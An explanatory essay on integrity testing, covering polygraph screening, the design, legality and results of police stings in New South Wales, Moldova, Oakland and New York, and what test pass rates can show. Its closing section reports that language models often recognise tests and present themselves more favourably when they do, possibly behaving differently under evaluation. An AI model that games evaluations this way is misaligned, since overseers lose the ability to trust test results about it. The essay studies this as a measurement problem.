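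An agency could find out whether its polygraph produces extra confessions by giving a polygraph examination to randomly chosen employees and an equally thorough interview without one to the rest. It would then count the serious admissions in each group that other evidence confirmed. Agencies tend to count only the admissions made in polygraph examinations, which doesn't show how many people would have confessed anyway. That count also mixes major offences with trivial ones, such as discussing work with a spouse, and misses spies who deny everything.

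There is even less evidence on deterrence. The Council thought a deterrent effect likely but was struck by how little research there was. The effect probably depends on people being unsure how strict the test is, since nobody is deterred by a test they know they will pass. A strict test may also deter honest people from applying. For example, a nuclear physicist with other job offers may prefer an employer who won't put her under suspicion because of a false positive.

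Both effects are weakest against the people an agency most wants to catch, because a trained spy who knows the test's limits has less reason to fear it. Publishing those limits may make the polygraph less frightening to everyone else too. But if agencies keep them secret, the officials who rely on the test may come to believe in it as much as the people who take it.

### Where the law allows polygraph tests

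The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers in the US from using polygraphs to screen job applicants or existing staff. Congress passed it largely because of doubts about whether such screening works. The act exempts some security firms and drug companies, and it lets employers investigating a specific loss test an employee they have reason to suspect. It doesn't apply to government employers, so the agencies where offenders are rarest and most dangerous can still test their staff.

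In 1999 the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, started a polygraph screening programme for about 1,300 employees in sensitive positions. A year later, Congress extended it to several thousand more. The Council's 2003 report concluded that polygraph tests weren't accurate enough to justify relying on them to screen these or other federal employees. *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2007) reports that on 30 October 2006 the department stopped using the tests to screen applicants and existing staff unless it had a specific cause. This brought its policy closer to the use of polygraphs in investigations, where a larger share of the people tested are guilty and the examiner may have something specific to ask about.

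Other agencies didn't follow. In 2003, eleven federal agencies were using polygraph tests to screen employees, and most US police departments were using them on applicants. Large agencies such as the CIA and the FBI still screen employees this way. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security gave employees polygraph tests to find out who had leaked information to journalists. A polygraph is more promising for finding the source of a known leak than for finding unknown spies, because the examiner can ask about a particular document. But if hundreds of people had access to the document and one leaked it, most of those who fail the test will still be innocent.

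Polygraph testing is also common outside the US. The American Polygraph Association has members in 58 countries, and one estimate puts the number of examiners in China at more than 8,000. Some private employers abroad can use polygraphs to screen staff, which American ones can't. *Building a second-opinion tool for classical polygraph* describes banks that test job candidates and regularly retest employees in sensitive roles, asking about matters such as gambling, bribery and fraud. Minor fraud is more common than spying, so a larger share of those who fail will be guilty than in screening for spies, but the questions are still general and the accuracy is uncertain.

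An employer that screens people with a polygraph should treat a failed test, like a high lie-scale score, only as a reason to investigate further. It should also take the same precautions with people who pass as with everyone else. A commission that studied security at the Energy Department's laboratories recommended changes in management and technology that would make spying harder to do and easier to detect. Such measures limit the damage done even by a spy who passes every test.

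## Planning a covert integrity test of police officers

In a covert integrity test, or sting, investigators stage a temptation that a police officer must believe is real, then watch what he does instead of interpreting his bodily reactions. A well-planned sting can produce strong evidence against an officer already under suspicion. It reveals much less about the rest of the force, and a court may reject the evidence if the testers pushed the officer into the offence.

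Suppose an undercover officer, posing as the owner of a laundrette, phones the police to say that someone has left a bag there with $340 in it. The money belongs to the police. The officer who collects the bag should count the money in front of the caller, give her a receipt and book the bag into the property store before his shift ends.

### Choosing whom to test

A targeted test is meant to catch or clear a specific officer. If three people have complained that money went missing after he handled their property, investigators can arrange for him to collect the bag used in the test. In a random test, the dispatcher sends whoever is free, and the main purpose is to make every officer wonder whether the next bag is a test. Some tests are hard to classify. *Integrity testing: an overview*, a chapter by an Australian parliamentary committee, gives the example of a force that tests a high-risk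 unit without intelligence about anyone in it.

The sociologist Gary Marx (1992), in *When the Guards Guard Themselves*, thought random tests make most sense when corruption is rampant but there are no particular suspects, and least sense when nobody has reason to suspect corruption. Newburn (1999), in a review of research on police corruption, borrows Marx's point that stings change the question from whether an officer is corrupt to whether he is corruptible. For example, an officer who has never stolen anything might still take $340 when he is short of money.

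Most forces that use stings prefer targeted ones. *Police Integrity Testing in Australia* (Prenzler and Ronken, 2001) surveyed the country's eight police agencies and found that three were running targeted tests and two were planning to. None ran random tests, except for drugs and alcohol. DCAF cites work by Henry (1990) suggesting that targeted tests expose more corruption. Investigators can tailor them to the allegation and make them more elaborate, so the officer is less likely to realise it is a test.

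Only random tests can show how common a kind of misconduct is, which is why Prenzler and Ronken saw a possible use for them as a "behavioral audit". If 200 randomly chosen officers each collect a lost bag and two steal from it, the best estimate is that 1% of the force would steal in that situation, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 3.6%. That estimate covers only theft from found property, and it will be too low if some officers recognised the test.

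### Choosing the temptation

The temptation should match the suspicion. The table gives some examples, most of them from the Australian committee.

| Suspected misconduct | Staged situation | What the testers check |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing found property | Someone hands in a bag of cash | Whether all the cash reaches the property store |
| Stealing from crime scenes | Valuables lie around at a fake burglary | Whether anything is missing after he leaves |
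| Taking bribes | A driver offers cash to avoid a fine | Whether he refuses and reports the offer |
| Leaking information | A police database contains a false entry | Whether he passes it on |
| Ignoring complaints | An investigator phones in a complaint about an officer | Whether staff record it |

London's Metropolitan Police introduced integrity testing in 1998, and Newburn reports a proposal a year later to adapt it to detect racism. That would need a different design, because one rude reply to a black caller proves little. The testers would have to compare how officers treat black and white callers who report the same thing.

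The temptation also has to be realistic. Homel (2002) argues in *Integrity testing* that a test should add surveillance to a situation officers already face, without adding any inducement. Officers regularly handle lost bags with a few hundred dollars in them. A bag with $20,000 might tempt an officer who would never steal in the ordinary course of his work, and might also make him suspicious. Marx says the FBI similarly limits how tempting an undercover offer can be, and also restricts how many times agents can approach the same person.

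Marx illustrates the danger with Abscam, an FBI operation that began in 1978, in which an agent posed as a rich sheik who wanted to buy political influence. Senator Harrison Williams twice rejected the agents' suggestions before he accepted money. Two Philadelphia councillors heard that a project to help their city would go ahead only if they accepted a gift. The agents asked for nothing improper in return, and the councillors could regard the money as a consulting fee. The courts convicted everyone arrested, but Marx didn't think legality was a sufficient standard.

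The laundrette test is better because the officer already knows the rules for found property and can easily follow them. If the force has no clear rule about when to book property in, the testers learn more about the force than about the officer from a late entry.

### Getting the officer to the scene

The call should come through the usual channel, since an unusual request from a supervisor could give the test away. But the fewer people who know about the test, the better, and a dispatcher who doesn't know may send a different officer. Investigators running a targeted test therefore need to know the suspect's shifts and area, and may need one trusted person in the control room. A random test can use any available officer.

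Officers must not recognise the person who plays the finder. Oakland's police once used criminology students as decoys to test whether officers stole from people they had arrested.

Ideally, the officer comes alone. Fear of being reported may stop him from stealing in front of a colleague. According to DCAF, random tests less often find an officer alone, because they usually start with an emergency call and other officers who hear it come too. A report of a lost bag is less likely to attract other officers. If two officers do arrive and $100 goes missing, the testers need to know which of them took it and whether the other saw. Testing a pair makes sense if investigators suspect both officers or want to know whether one will report the other.

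The testers also need a plan for an officer who reacts unexpectedly. Marx describes a case in Bridgeport, Connecticut, in which an FBI informer offered the police superintendent $5,000. The superintendent pretended to be interested, arrested the informer and later tried to have the FBI agents arrested for bribery. Prenzler's *Senior police managers' views on integrity testing, and drug and alcohol testing* lists conflicts and injuries among the possible unintended consequences. A fake burglary is more dangerous than a lost bag, because the officer may expect to meet a burglar.

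### Recording what happens

Before the test, two people should count the money, photograph the notes and seal a written record. Hidden cameras can then cover the counter where the officer collects the bag, and investigators can compare the contents of the property store with the record. In a Los Angeles case, investigators treated cash and goods at an electronics shop with an invisible substance that would rub off on anyone who touched them. They then set off the shop's alarm and watched two officers carry out the marked items.

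A partial recording can make an innocent person look guilty. During an FBI investigation of judges in Cleveland, a court bailiff named Marvin Bray secretly recorded himself asking a judge for a routine favour. Outside the judge's office, he added a remark to the recording about an envelope he had supposedly left on the table for the judge, and later passed the tape off as proof of a bribe. A video showing the judge's hands, or a second witness, would have exposed the trick. In the laundrette, the woman should never be the only source of evidence about how much money she handed over.

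Cameras that officers know about can't replace a covert recording. Moldova's police had put cameras in patrol cars, but people at a 2016 workshop there said officers covered the cameras or turned them away before accepting bribes from undercover agents.

### Deciding what counts as failure

The testers should decide what counts as failure before the officer arrives, or they may be tempted to change the definition to fit what he did. An Oakland police order, reprinted in the Oakland Office of the Inspector General's *NSA Task 3 C* (2025), lists four possible test results. The table applies them to the laundrette.

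| What the officer does | Result |
|---|---|
| Books in the bag and all $340 on time | Pass |
| Books in the bag with $240 and keeps $100 | Fail (criminal) |
| Leaves the bag in his car overnight and books in all the money the next day | Fail (administrative) |
| Gets an urgent call and never collects the bag | Inconclusive |

The third officer is careless or perhaps undecided, but the testers have no evidence that he is a thief. If a force counts him as a failure, it should report procedural failures separately from crimes. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a high failure rate reflects crime or only late paperwork.

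Bribe offers are harder to judge. Suppose the woman says, "Nobody will miss it. Let's split it." The officer refuses, books in the bag and doesn't mention what she said. He has been honest about the money, but many forces require officers to report such offers. Marx gives several reasons why people don't, such as thinking that no harm was done or feeling awkward about turning in someone who meant to be generous.

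He also describes "double testing", which checks whether people refuse a corrupt offer and then whether they report it. He worries that a supervisor could use the second part to get rid of a good worker they dislike. Before testing reporting, a force should make sure officers know they must report corrupt offers and have an easy way to do so.

### Acting on the result

A single pass doesn't clear a suspect. Suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that the officer steals from found property, and that a thief takes something from 40% of the bags he handles. The chance that he is a thief after one pass is

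(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5%

After three passes it is about 18%, if he hasn't realised he is being tested. Some forces nevertheless require a pass for promotion. In Moldova, for example, candidates for chief of the police inspectorate must pass an integrity test.

If the officer steals, investigators can arrest him or keep watching to find out who else is involved. Marx describes a related dilemma in which New York's mayor, Ed Koch, could have kept an investigation going by reappointing a corrupt official, but refused because of the damage the official could do in the meantime. A procedural failure may call for discipline, another test or better training. In New South Wales, testing revealed 96 management issues and led to a new training scheme for managers.

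The force also has to decide what to disclose about a test. Explaining the laundrette test to an officer who passed may reassure him, but it also lets his colleagues learn what to look for. Oakland's order requires a supervisor to check whether a report could jeopardise other tests before anyone sends the report's lessons to the training section.

### A badly run test in Oakland

Practice can fall far short of a written plan, as it did in Oakland. A 2003 lawsuit settlement requires the city's police department to test officers who face repeated allegations of misconduct. When the Office of the Inspector General asked for all the tests from 2024, the department sent 19 reports, but 18 of them were on other checks, such as audits of police phones.

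The one real test was surveillance without a staged temptation. Investigators watched an officer five times over 22 days, always on the same two days of the week and never after 8 pm. One session lasted only 20 minutes, and in another they lost sight of the officer twice. They found no evidence of misconduct and recorded a pass. The inspectors concluded that the evidence didn't support a pass, and "inconclusive" seems the right result under the department's own definitions.

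The department also knew of no officer who had ever failed one of its tests. Its officers may be honest, but a programme this weak would rarely catch anyone. The police chief replied that two full-time sergeants were responsible for nearly 1,000 members of the department. He promised to set realistic annual targets and revise the order, which had not changed since 2010, by 31 October 2025.

### Entrapment and other legal limits

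In US federal law, a defendant can claim entrapment if government agents induced him to commit a crime that he wasn't predisposed to commit. Merely giving him an opportunity doesn't count as inducement. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had ordered illegal pornography after government agents posing as various organisations had written to him for more than two years. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he was predisposed to commit the crime before the agents first approached him. The philosophers' example of the electrical wire that becomes live only when someone tests it raises much the same question.

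An officer who pockets $100 as soon as he leaves the laundrette would have a weak entrapment defence, because nobody encouraged him and his quick response is evidence of predisposition. His defence would be stronger if the woman had suggested three times that they split the money and he had refused twice before agreeing. Some states focus on the agents' behaviour instead. In California, the test is whether that behaviour would be likely to induce a normally law-abiding person to commit the offence.

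The European Court of Human Rights considered a sting in *Ramanauskas v. Lithuania* (2008). An officer from an anti-corruption unit had offered a Lithuanian prosecutor $3,000 to help get someone acquitted. The prosecutor refused at first but agreed after the officer repeated the offer. The Court ruled that the prosecutor's conviction violated his right to a fair trial, because the police had not investigated in an "essentially passive" way and had no objective evidence that he had taken bribes before. If a defendant makes a plausible claim of incitement, the prosecution must disprove it.

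Under this approach, handing an officer a supposedly lost bag is easier to defend than offering a bribe, and offering a bribe to an officer nobody suspects is especially risky. Newburn quotes the philosopher John Kleinig's objection that when police entrap someone, "we lack an evidentiary basis" for thinking of that person as a criminal. Kleinig's objection also applies when the officer faces only dismissal, even where entrapment is a defence only to criminal charges.

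Australia has no entrapment defence, but its courts can exclude improperly obtained evidence. The Parliament of Australia's *Committee's previous findings in relation to integrity testing* explains that officials can't authorise an undercover operation likely to induce someone to commit an offence he wouldn't otherwise have intended. The Attorney-General's Department told the committee that no special legislation is needed to leave a wallet on a table. Special legislation is needed when testers would have to break the law, for example by handling drugs.

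Moldova went further and passed a law in December 2013 on integrity testing of public officials in general, including judges. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, objected that giving one body such a broad mandate could threaten judges' independence and intrude on their private lives, according to IPN's *Venice Commission offers opinion on integrity testing*. The Commission wanted a clearer definition of the mandate and criteria for judging performance.

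The Constitutional Court ruled on the law on 16 April 2015. The *Newsletter* (2015) of LRCM, a Moldovan legal organisation, announced that the law was unconstitutional, but IPN's *Constitutional Court pronounces on testing of professional integrity of judges* reports that the court struck down only some articles. The court's president said the state could test any public official, but that the method and the institution in charge were the problem. By September 2015, the justice ministry was receiving comments on a draft amendment.

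One reason to put an outside body in charge of testing is that it is less likely than the police to protect police officers. But if that body answers to the government, it may use its power to pressure judges.

### Results from New South Wales and Moldova

New South Wales began targeted testing in the 1990s, drawing heavily on New York's programme. DCAF dates the following results to 1999 alone, but the Australian committee says they cover all operations up to then. The numbers come from the committee's percentages.

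| Result | Tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 33 | 37% |
| Passed | 24 | 27% |
| Sent for further investigation | 11 | 12% |
| Inconclusive or abandoned | 22 | 24% |
| Total | 90 | 100% |

Of the 57 tests that ended in a clear pass or fail, 58% were failures. The failed tests led to 51 criminal charges, 54% of them against police officers and the rest against other staff and civilians. Three officers lost their jobs and ten resigned.

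These figures don't mean that 37% of the state's police were corrupt, because investigators had picked people they already suspected. Let *b* be the share of corrupt officers in a force, and suppose that investigators are *k* times as likely to test a corrupt officer as an honest one. If every corrupt officer fails and every honest one passes, the failure rate is

kb / (kb + 1 − b)

A failure rate of 37% could come from a force in which 23% of officers are corrupt and *k* is 2, or from one in which 3% are corrupt and *k* is 20. The failure rate can also rise because investigators get better at choosing suspects, even if the force hasn't changed.

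Prenzler and Ronken thought the success of such programmes in finding misconduct suggested that testing might be essential. The results show that suspicion was often justified and that a sting could provide evidence to support it. They don't show how many of these officers could have been caught in other ways, or whether other officers became more honest.

As evidence of a wider effect, DCAF says that internal reports of corruption in Moldova rose by 58% after the country introduced testing, because officers became more willing to break the "code of silence". But its source is from 2013, and the testing law dates from 23 December of that year, so the rise may have come before tests under the law began. DCAF also doesn't give the number of reports, so the rise could be a few dozen extra reports or a few hundred.

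Even a reliable figure would be hard to interpret. Suppose that officers in one force get 1,000 bribe offers a year. They accept 400, refuse 600 and report 100 of the ones they refuse. After testing begins, reports rise by 58% to 158. There are at least three possible explanations:

- Officers who would have refused anyway now report more offers. They still accept 400 bribes.
- Officers refuse and report 58 offers that they would previously have accepted, so they now accept 342.
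- Testers made 58 extra offers, and officers reported all of them. Nothing else has changed.

A police chief would hope for the second explanation, but even if it is right, officers could be acting more from fear of a test than from honesty. An officer may report a stranger's offer because it looks like a sting and still take money from a tow-truck driver he has known for years. To check for this, the force could leave out the staged offers and see whether reports about familiar contacts have risen as well as reports about strangers.

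### Whether stings are worth it

Supporters of stings argue that ordinary investigations miss much police corruption because nobody complains. The person who pays a bribe and the officer who takes it both get what they want. A sting doesn't depend on either of them reporting it.

Stings may also deter other officers. Homel, who compared them with random breath tests for drivers, thought random stings could work if they were regular and highly visible. They expose every officer to the same risk, including those who think they are too clever to get caught. A thief's risk depends on the share of bags that are staged. If officers collect 1,000 real bags and 100 staged ones a year, one bag in 11 is a test. A thief who steals from ten bags then has a 61% chance of stealing from at least one staged bag. With only ten staged bags a year, the chance is about 9%.

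This effect is expensive to achieve. The Australian Federal Police estimated that its own testing unit would cost A$8 million. If that paid for 90 tests and 33 officers failed, each failure would have cost about A$240,000 to find. Western Australia's police saved money by giving the work to a larger covert unit instead of a separate team that might look for reasons to run tests.

Publicising tests costs less than staging them. Police Magazine's *Baltimore Officers to Face Integrity Tests, New Commissioner Says* (2018) reports that Baltimore's new police commissioner announced random tests that year, such as planting cash on a park bench, and said good officers had "nothing to worry about". But officers may stop worrying about tests if few follow, and naming the bait helps them recognise it. Marx also warned that some officers will become more careful rather than more honest.

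Police unions mostly worry about trust. The Australian Federal Police Association told the parliamentary committee that officers work in dangerous places where they have to rely on each other, and that testing shows them their employer doesn't trust them. A senior officer from Western Australia thought his colleagues would get over even random tests if managers used them fairly. According to DCAF, Henry argued that a force in which officers cover for each other may need some mistrust. Fear of a test can also give honest officers an excuse not to join in when colleagues steal. But constant testing may make officers avoid any situation that could be a trap, such as collecting lost property.

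The most serious risk may be misuse. The association's Jim Torr imagined corrupt senior officers using a test to get rid of a junior whistleblower. They could send him a few obscene emails, watch what he did with them and dismiss him for breaking the internet policy. Marx notes that internal investigations tend to target lower-ranking people, because senior people have more information and more power to stop an investigation. An outside body should therefore be able to see why investigators chose each target, who approved the test and which suspects they decided not to test. The committee supported targeted testing on balance, and wanted Australia's federal anti-corruption commission to monitor it.

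When Marx wrote in 1992, nobody had systematically evaluated governments' use of stings against their own staff, so he couldn't say whether they worked better than other measures. Some alternatives are simple, such as requiring two people to be present whenever officers count money and having both sign for it. That would make any money they count harder to steal, not only money planted for a test.

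## The New York Police Department's integrity testing program

The New South Wales programme drew heavily on the one in New York, where the police department was already testing officers with supposedly lost wallets in the 1970s. The department began random testing in the 1990s, after a scandal over officers who robbed and protected drug dealers. Outside monitors later found that the random tests had become too routine and that officers might recognise them. The department replied that even recognisable tests deter misconduct. That may be partly true, but a test that officers recognise can't show how they behave when they don't think they are being tested.

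### How the department stopped looking for corruption

In December 1971, Detective Frank Serpico told the Knapp Commission, a city inquiry into police corruption, that dishonest officers should fear honest ones, not the other way round. The inquiry found widespread corruption, much of it organised bribery in which police took money to ignore crimes such as illegal bookmaking. The police commissioner, Patrick Murphy, then made commanders personally answerable for corruption among their officers. The department also placed an integrity control officer in each precinct, and the City of New York's *The NYPDs Role and Utlization of the Integrity Control Officer* (1996) later reviewed that role. The wallet tests of the 1970s were simple to score, because testers only had to check whether the cash had reached the property store.

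A second inquiry, the Mollen Commission, began in 1992. Its final report, *Anatomy of Failure* (1994), credits Murphy's reforms with quickly ending much of the corruption. But the department had nothing in place to sustain the effort, and its controls had virtually collapsed. Internal Affairs investigators spent more than half their time on work other than investigations. Almost half of the department's corruption investigators had never taken the compulsory basic training course. Internal Affairs often placed its undercover officers in the precincts with the least corruption. One officer recalled his commander saying at roll call that he knew his officers were committing corrupt acts, and that anyone who got caught should keep quiet.

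The Mollen Commission blamed the department's reluctance to look for corruption on fear of scandal. Daniel Sullivan, who had been in charge of the department's corruption controls, testified that it was "paranoid over bad press". Any institution that tests itself may have the same fear. Suppose two precincts each have ten thieves, and only the first runs stings, which catch four of them. Only the first precinct then appears to have a corruption problem. The commission therefore wanted a permanent outside body to check that the department was still looking for corruption.

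### What officers thought of stings in 1993

The NYPD replaced its Internal Affairs division with a new Internal Affairs Bureau in 1993. Between August and December that year, the bureau held discussions with 23 groups of officers, more than 300 people in all, and asked them about integrity tests and other topics. A computer randomly picked the members of 20 groups from officers with similar backgrounds, and the researchers took notes without recording names.

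| Group | Targeted tests | Random tests |
|---|---|---|
| Officers in general | Widely accepted | Split |
| Captains | Nearly all in favour | Nearly all in favour |
| Guardians Association, which represents Black officers | In favour, but worried about unfair use against minorities | All but two against |
| Policewomen's Endowment Association | In favour, if they ignore petty faults | In favour, if they ignore petty faults |

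The summary of the bureau's report says few officers trusted random tests, but the main text says most opinion was favourable. Both could be true, because an officer can support random testing in principle and still doubt that Internal Affairs will do it fairly. Some participants suspected that investigators were targeting particular people with supposedly random tests.

Many of the participants' complaints were about punishment for minor faults. An earlier anti-corruption campaign had punished many officers for small administrative violations, and participants feared that stings would do the same. They wanted tests to address only serious corruption. They also wanted the department to tell officers when they had passed and record the result in their files, which otherwise contained mostly negative information.

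Officers liked random drug tests much more than integrity tests. The department was testing 20% of its officers for drugs each year, and every group suggested testing more. This may be partly because a drug test detects only drug use, while an investigator watching how an officer handles a wallet can also notice that he has filled in a form wrongly.

The people who asked these questions worked for Internal Affairs, so officers who wanted to look good had a reason to praise its tests. But participants freely called its investigators inexperienced and petty, and many admitted that they wouldn't openly report a corrupt colleague. People who were only trying to make a good impression probably wouldn't have said these things.

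Officers' reluctance to report corruption is one of the better arguments for stings. Most ordinary officers said they would report only the worst offences, such as selling drugs, and would rather do so anonymously. Lieutenants wrongly believed that the officers they supervised would readily come forward. Officers who report colleagues also risk retaliation. The Mollen Commission interviewed a captain who had disciplined subordinates and reported corruption, and who was then assigned to 38 different commands over his career. Officers at each new command usually knew his reputation before he arrived. At one command someone burned his locker, and at another someone slashed his tyres.

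### Two purposes for random tests

The Mollen Commission concluded in July 1994 that the vast majority of officers were honest, but that corruption had become more serious where it remained. One officer, Michael Dowd, had dealt drugs and protected major drug operations. Another, Kevin Hembury, belonged to a group that raided drug locations almost daily to steal cash.

A lost wallet is a poor test for detecting officers who rob drug dealers with colleagues they trust. Such an officer may still hand in a stranger's wallet, perhaps because the money isn't worth the risk. Officers in the focus groups also thought random tests might discourage minor offences but wouldn't deter hardened criminals.

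The department had ambitious plans for random tests. According to an abstract from the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs, they were meant to provide the first scientific measure of corruption in the force. CSVR (2003), a South African research centre, says the tests were also meant to create an "aura of omni-presence" around Internal Affairs, so that officers would think anyone they dealt with, including a criminal suspect, might be working for the bureau.

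One programme can do both only if officers can't tell a test from a real situation. If they treat every lost wallet as a possible test, they will hand in the real ones too, and a low failure rate will correctly indicate that they steal few wallets. But if they can pick out the staged wallets, the failure rate will be low even if they steal many real ones.

The officers tested also weren't a random sample of the force. Investigators often ran tests in places where they already had some general intelligence about corruption, according to the Commission to Combat Police Corruption's *Fifth Annual Report of the Commission* (2001). That makes sense for catching thieves but distorts estimates of how many officers would steal. Suppose 10% of officers work in high-risk places, and 5% of them would steal, compared with 1% of other officers. The rate for the whole force would be 1.4%, but tests held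 only in the high-risk places would put it at about 5%.

### What the outside monitors found

Mayor Rudolph Giuliani created the Commission to Combat Police Corruption in February 1995, on the Mollen Commission's advice. Its *Sixth Annual Report of the Commission* (2001) describes five unpaid members, all chosen by the mayor, who could audit the department's work but could rarely investigate officers themselves. The City Council had wanted a more powerful body, but the courts rejected its version. The commission came to think its limited power was useful, because Internal Affairs would share less with a rival investigator. But auditors who depend on the department's records may miss anything left out of them.

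The commission hired the accounting firm KPMG Peat Marwick to review the random tests, and published the review in December 1996. Unconfirmed figures for the programme suggest that random tests were much simpler than targeted ones. The most complex scenarios made up 3% of random tests and 36% of targeted ones, and officers were alone in 18% of random tests and 67% of targeted ones. In 15 of 40 random tests, officers seemed not to notice the bait.

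If these figures are right, about four in five random tests checked whether an officer would steal in front of someone else. That is useful to know in a force where groups of officers have stolen together. But a thief who hides his stealing from colleagues would usually pass, and a pass is not evidence that an officer can resist the money if he never saw it.

The Commission to Combat Police Corruption examined a sample of random and targeted tests from 1998 and 1999, including the tapes. It considered the programme sophisticated but thought the random scenarios had become too routine. Targeted tests were generally more creative and realistic, though some didn't match the allegation closely enough. For instance, if an officer suspected of taking bribes passed a test about found property, the result wouldn't show whether the officer took bribes.

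Recording was another weakness. Equipment often failed, and sometimes investigators didn't try to record the test. Without a tape, it is hard to tell an officer who resisted the bait from one who never saw it, and harder to prove that an officer failed. The department replied that recording wasn't always feasible. The Internal Affairs unit that checked the quality of investigations didn't routinely review tapes of integrity tests until the commission raised the matter.

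Staffing may help explain why the scenarios became stale. The department drafted officers who had applied for investigative jobs to serve two years in Internal Affairs. The commission interviewed about 40 former members, and most had been eager to finish their two years, though they came to think well of the work. They had worried about being called rats, and they earned less overtime. Someone who will soon leave has little time to learn how to stage a convincing scene and may prefer to reuse one that worked before. The commission recommended a minimum of three years, but the department hadn't adopted this by early 2001.

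Investigators with a specific allegation don't always need to stage a temptation. In one case the commission praised, a caller accused a school safety agent of having an unlicensed pistol, among other things. An investigator interviewed the caller within a day and had him phone the agent while the bureau recorded the call. The agent incriminated himself, and investigators got a search warrant and found the pistol. They also cleared him of keeping students' property. The evidence was easier to interpret because nobody had tempted the agent to do anything new.

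### Whether a recognisable test still deters

The commission argued that repeating a scenario makes it easier to recognise and less of a deterrent. The department disagreed. It considered its tests realistic and believed that even easily identifiable ones were a meaningful deterrent.

The earlier example of lost bags shows why the commission was worried. With 1,000 real bags and 100 staged ones, a thief who stole from ten had a 61% chance of getting caught. If he recognises 80 of the staged bags and leaves them alone, only 20 of the remaining 1,020 are tests, and his chance of getting caught falls to about 18%. If he recognises all 100, it falls to zero.

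Officers can also make the opposite mistake and take an ordinary incident for a sting. In the 1993 focus groups, they told many stories about tests that they or their colleagues had faced. Department records did not confirm many of these, so some officers had presumably made this mistake. If officers wrongly suspect 300 of the 1,000 real bags and hand them in untouched, the programme protects those 300 bags even if nobody ever fails a test. In that case the department is right that a familiar scenario can deter, provided it is familiar because it resembles ordinary police work and not because the department keeps reusing the same actor and wallet.

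The department could check this by running new scenarios alongside the old ones. If officers recognise the old ones, they should fail the new ones more often. But this would require many tests, roughly 770 of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 3%.

Deterrence also depends on what happens to officers who fail. Some failures lead to internal discipline, and the commission found serious delays in the department's disciplinary system. Half of the cases it sampled took about a year to close after charges were filed, and another quarter took at least 17 months. Officers who see a colleague keep working for a year after failing a test may conclude that failing doesn't matter much.

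### What 100 passes can show

Suppose the department runs 100 random tests and nobody fails. Let *p* be the share of officers who would steal in that situation, and assume for now that all of them would take the bait. The chance of getting 100 passes in a row is then

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

This equals 5% when *p* is about 3%. If more than 3% of officers were thieves, a clean run like this would happen less than 5% of the time, so the department can be 95% confident that the share is below about 3%.

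That is reassuring only if thieves really do fail. If *n* is the number of tests and *c* is the chance that a thief who is tested takes the bait, the upper limit is approximately

3 / (n × c)

The table shows how the limit changes under different assumptions. The second row uses the unconfirmed figure that 15 in 40 officers missed the bait, and the last row uses the figure that 18% were alone.

| Assumption | Thieves who fail when tested | Upper limit on the share of thieves | Thieves in a force of 10,000, at most |
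|---|---|---|---|
| Every thief takes the bait | 100% | 3.0% | 300 |
| 15 in 40 officers never notice the bait | 62.5% | 4.8% | 480 |
| 15 in 40 never notice, and half of the thieves who do notice recognise the test | 31.25% | 9.6% | 960 |
| Every thief notices the bait but steals only when alone | 18% | 17% | 1,700 |

These are upper limits, so the true number of thieves could be zero in every row. But the same perfect record is compatible with three times as many thieves in the third row as in the first. The department would need 320 tests without a failure to bring the limit in the third row back down to 3%.

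The two problems in the third row need different solutions. If a good video shows that an officer never looked at the money, the department can record the test as inconclusive instead of a pass. Telling whether an officer recognised the test is much harder, because he will act exactly as an honest officer would and has no reason to mention his suspicions. The department can only guess how often this happens, and the limit depends heavily on that guess.

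### Later results

In 2002 the department reportedly ran 486 integrity tests and recorded 54 failures, a rate of 11%. It would need far more tests for the comparison between old and new scenarios, and readers can infer little about the force from these totals without more detail. For example, the department could have run 386 random tests with 14 failures and 100 targeted tests with 40 failures. The failure rate would be under 4% for officers chosen at random and 40% for those already under suspicion.

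The total may also include procedural failures. If 12 of the 14 officers who failed random tests had only filled in a form late, the rate of criminal failures would be about 0.5%.

The department has also used stings to look for officers who lose their temper. City Journal described a programme called Force-Related Integrity Testing, then two years old, which provoked officers who did not know they were being tested. In about 90 tests, four officers reportedly failed, a rate of 4.4% (95% confidence interval about 1% to 11%).

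A test that provokes an officer is harder to design than a lost-wallet test. Suppose an actor insults an officer who has stopped his car. The officer may be entitled to order him out of the car or even restrain him, so the testers have to agree beforehand on how much force would be too much. The actor could also get hurt before anyone can step in. But provocation tests look for excessive force, which a lost-wallet test can't reveal.

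Stings are a small part of what Internal Affairs does. According to another abstract from the Office of Justice Programs, the bureau received about 22,000 calls a year, but only about 1,500 became corruption cases. About a third of these involved drugs. Investigators have to rely on witnesses, records and surveillance for most of these allegations.

### Who watches the testers now

The monitoring commission, the Commission to Combat Police Corruption, still exists, although most of its work concerns ordinary investigations. For its *Twenty-Second Annual Report of the Commission* (2025), it reviewed 46 Internal Affairs investigations that closed in 2022 and 35 that closed in 2023. Its staff also attend meetings where the bureau's investigators present their cases, and can ask questions or suggest further steps.

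The same report describes turmoil at the top of the department, which matters here because Internal Affairs runs the integrity tests and their independence depends on who is in charge. Edward Caban resigned as police commissioner in September 2024, soon after federal authorities reportedly executed a warrant at his home. After Jessica Tisch took over that November, the department removed the head of Internal Affairs and transferred everyone in the unit that investigates high-ranking staff.

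Until 2023, the commission's director chose which current investigations Internal Affairs would present to the police commissioner at regular briefings. Since the middle of that year, the bureau has asked for her suggestions but made the final choice itself, so it could present only its best work. The commission can still see almost all of the bureau's cases at other meetings, which gives it a way to find out if this is happening.

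## Testing AI systems that can recognise a test

An officer who recognises a staged wallet can hand it in and keep the next real one. Companies that build AI systems have a similar problem, because the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can often tell a test from ordinary use. Models describe themselves more favourably on a questionnaire when they recognise it, and their answers have so far been a poor guide to how they act. It is less clear whether recognising a test makes a model behave better. Some experiments have found that behaviour changes and others have found very little change, and some of the methods used may alter behaviour for other reasons.

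### What a disposition is in a language model

A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far, then picks one and repeats. Developers first train it to predict text that people have written. They then train it further by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or that pass automatic checks.

Because a model's choice of words is partly random, we can express its disposition to lie as a probability. If a developer makes the same request 1,000 times, in a new conversation each time, and the model lies in 30 of them, its rate of lying in that situation is about 3%. No employer could do this with an applicant, who would remember the earlier attempts. But a slightly reworded request might produce a very different rate. To call a model honest, we would want the rate to stay low across many kinds of request, including ones that don't look like tests.

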